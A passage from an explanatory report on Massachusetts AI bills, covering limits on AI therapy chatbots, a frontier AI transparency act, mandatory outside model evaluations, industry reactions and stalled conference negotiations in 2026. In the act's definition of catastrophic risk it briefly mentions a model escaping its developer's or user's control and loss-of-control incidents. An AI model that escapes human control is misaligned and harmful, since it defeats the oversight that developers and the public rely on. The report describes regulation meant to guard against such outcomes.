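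The larger change is for companies that offer a chatbot for anxiety directly to the public, with no clinician involved. H.1974 did not cover them because it defined mental health services as those that a licensed professional provides. S.2632 defines therapy by its purpose, which is to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health. No person or company could offer or advertise therapy unless a licensed professional conducted it. These companies would be breaking the law, and the state could fine them even though they hold no professional license.

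S.2632 exempts self-help materials and educational resources that do not claim to offer therapy, so the company might avoid the ban by removing the word "therapy" from its advertising and calling the chatbot a wellness tool. Shumate and colleagues had warned about this kind of relabeling. The division would have to decide whether a chatbot that responds to a user's distress is "self-help material", which is debatable. The exemption for peer support would be harder to use, because it covers only services that people with lived experience provide. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is probably outside the ban, even if people often confide in it, unless its developer offers it as therapy.

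### Amendment 76

In July 2026 Moore tried to get the therapy and insurance rules enacted faster by offering them as amendment 76 to the economic development bill, a large spending package the Senate was about to pass. The amendment, *Senate No. 3206* (2026), also directed the state's Health Policy Commission to study AI in medical care and report by August 2027.

Moore's amendment fixed a serious error in S.2632. The earlier text allowed only a "licensed professional" to provide therapy but left physicians out of the definition, so, read literally, it would have barred psychiatrists from offering therapy. The amendment added psychiatrists to the definition, which also made them subject to the limits on AI.

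It now also let software detect a client's emotions if the professional reviewed and approved the result. An AI system that contacted patients about appointments or billing could not mislead them into thinking it was human. Enforcement moved to the Bureau of Health Professions Licensure, and the maximum penalty stayed the same.

It is unclear whether the Senate adopted amendment 76. The Massachusetts Senate's announcement of the bill's passage, *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026), describes 22 adopted amendments, and amendment 76 is not among them. But the list is incomplete, since it includes only one of Comerford's six adopted amendments, the one on agritourism. The Senate printed amendment 76 as a numbered document, as it did with two amendments it adopted, but it had also printed Moore's cybersecurity amendment of June 2024,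 which apparently failed.

### Where the therapy rules came from

S.2632 and H.1974 have the same subject, and both make a licensed professional responsible for the AI, but S.2632 may not be based on H.1974. When a legislator refiles a bill, the legislature may mark it as "similar matter" from the previous session. S.49, a 2025 bill on cybersecurity and AI, has such a note naming S.2539. S.2632 has no such note for H.1974, and its official history traces it only to S.46. The missing note is only weak evidence against a link, because a committee wrote S.2632 and the note may appear only on bills that legislators file.

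The committee very probably adapted the therapy section, including its ban on AI therapy, from an Illinois law and did not build on Cutler's system of board approval. The section is headed "Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources", the name of a law Illinois enacted in August 2025, a month before the hearing on S.46. It refers to "this State", where Massachusetts statutes normally use "the commonwealth". It also lists the "licensed clinical professional counselor", an Illinois title, whereas Massachusetts licenses mental health counselors.

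### The return of S.2539

S.49 has a much clearer link to S.2539, the technology committee's 2023 draft, which Moore and Eldridge refiled under the same title. The committee heard S.49 in April 2025 and reported it favorably on 12 May, according to the Massachusetts Legislature. That was more than seven months earlier in the session than the committee had produced S.2539. S.49 then went to Senate Ways and Means, where S.2539 had died, and was still there in March 2026.

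S.49 kept the board on automated decisions, along with the data clauses from S.31. So a small part of Finegold's ChatGPT-drafted bill was before the legislature three years after he filed it, though still only as a list of matters for a future board to regulate.

Another part of S.49, a ban on robots equipped with weapons, made more progress. It would exempt the military, defense contractors and police bomb disposal. In July 2026 the Senate adopted similar restrictions as an amendment to the economic development bill.

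### Finegold's rules for frontier AI

By 2026 Finegold was Senate chair of the Joint Committee on Economic Development and Emerging Technologies, and he used the economic development bill to return to AI regulation. Governor Healey's original proposal had no AI safety rules, but the Senate version, *Senate No. 3178*, included a Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Senate Ways and Means approved that version 16 to 0 on 16 July. California had enacted a law of the same name in 2025.

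The act would apply to companies that develop "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (1 followed by 26 zeros). This threshold is far higher than the one billion parameters in S.31. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment) of text. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore use about 0.1% of the operations needed to qualify, so the 2026 act would not cover its developer, although S.31 would have covered the company operating it.

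The 2026 act also makes clear who is responsible by applying to whoever trained the model, whereas S.31 did not define "operating" a model. Most of the act's duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies.

These companies would have to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or causing at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

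A company releasing a new frontier model would have to publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers would also have to include summaries of their risk assessments. Every three months, they would send the attorney general a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Rules that applied only at release would not cover some of the risk, because a company's most capable system may be unreleased.

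Frontier developers would have to tell the attorney general within 15 days about any critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters) or a loss of control that injures someone. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act would also protect employees who report serious dangers or violations. The attorney general could sue large developers for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

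### Outside evaluations

Amendment 471, which Senator Rush offered and the Senate adopted, went further. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require large developers to publish a report on their models' catastrophic risks at least every 180 days. They would also have to hire outside organizations for an annual audit and for an independent evaluation at least every 120 days.

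The audit would check whether the company had followed the act and its own framework. The evaluation would examine how dangerous the models were. Evaluators would have access to the company's most capable models and to unredacted documents, and would state whether they disagreed with the company's risk report. They would publish their findings, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. The company could pay them at market rates but could not make payment depend on the result.

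The attorney general would have to set standards for evaluators and consider licensing them, in a plan due within a year of the act's effective date. The audit and evaluation rules could take effect as early as 1 January 2027, so some evaluations might come due before the state had decided who was qualified to do them.

| Subject | S.31 (2023) | Senate rules (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Generative models with at least one billion parameters | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
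| Risks | Any reasonably foreseeable risk | Catastrophic risks |
| Risk assessments | By the company, with no duty to publish | Published by the company and checked by outside evaluators |
| Watermark or authentication | Required | No equivalent |
| Consent for use of personal data | Required | No equivalent |
| Discrimination | Ban on discriminatory use | No equivalent |
| Registration with the attorney general | Required | No registry; incident reports and risk summaries |
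| Enforcement | Attorney general, under chapter 93A | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation |

The two proposals share a sponsor and an enforcer, and both require companies to assess risks, but little else from S.31 remains. The new proposal drops the watermark, which Finegold had called the most important part of S.31. Its rules are much more demanding for a few large companies but don't apply to the many smaller ones that S.31 would have covered.

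They would also do little about AI therapy. A company offering a chatbot for anxiety would have no duties under the act unless it had trained a frontier model. If it built the chatbot on another company's frontier model, that model's developer would have duties, but only for catastrophic risks. Bad advice that led one user to self-harm would fall far below the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. In the Senate's package, only amendment 76 dealt directly with that kind of harm.

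### Support and opposition

Finegold argued in the Senate's announcement that the state could protect people from catastrophes and still compete for AI business. The same bill authorized $75 million for grants to develop and apply AI. Finegold's case for acting early had changed little since 2023: "AI is here, and it's moving fast."

The companies most affected disagreed about the proposal. Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that Anthropic supported it and called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Anthropic wanted states to adopt stricter rules while there was no federal standard. OpenAI preferred that states copy Illinois's 2026 law, which requires one outside audit a year. Google also opposed the Massachusetts proposal, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent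 model evaluations* (2026), a newsletter summary of a report by The Information.

Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, told Ryan that inconsistent rules would bring confusion, not safety. He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. The comparison fairly describes the extra work, but it also shows why supporters want the evaluations, since a company can follow its own safety rules and still have a dangerous model if those rules are weak.

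OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against some of the risks lawmakers feared. Amendment 471 does not require an evaluation before a model is released, so any delay would be indirect. Evaluations every four months would take up staff time, and a company might hold back a model to avoid a critical public report. Either could plausibly delay a release, but much less than a rule requiring approval beforehand.

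A more practical worry is that there may be too few qualified evaluators. CCIA, which had opposed S.31, and other technology groups made a similar argument against the Illinois law, saying that an audit requirement was premature without certified auditors or agreed methods. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls this argument weak. The argument is stronger in Massachusetts, where evaluators would have to judge the models themselves three times a year.

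### The conference committee

The House had passed its economic development bill, H.5576, by 148 to 2 on 8 July, without any frontier AI rules. The Senate replaced the House text with its own and passed the bill just after midnight on 24 July. The House refused the change, and on 30 July the two chambers sent the bill to a conference committee of three senators and three representatives to negotiate a single text.

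The Senate's three negotiators were Finegold, Michael Rodrigues and Peter Durant, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. Representatives Aaron Michlewitz, Carole Fiola and Michael Soter negotiated for the House. Finegold was a strong advocate for the AI rules, but the House negotiators had none of their own to defend and could ask for concessions in return for accepting the Senate's. New York's experience was discouraging, because its legislature had passed an AI safety bill with an audit requirement that was dropped in later negotiations, in which the industry had a strong influence.

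In earlier sessions, lawmakers had a 31 July deadline for major votes. New rules let them hold formal sessions on conference bills after that date (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). This kept the bill under consideration through the autumn, but also left lawmakers under less pressure to finish it.

The negotiators had not agreed by 3 December 2026. Michlewitz, who chairs House Ways and Means, said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in conference, while Rodrigues, his Senate counterpart, was optimistic. Both chambers would have to approve any compromise, and Healey would then have to sign it. If the chambers do not approve one by the end of the session on 5 January 2027, the bill will die, and Finegold or another legislator will have to file the AI rules again.
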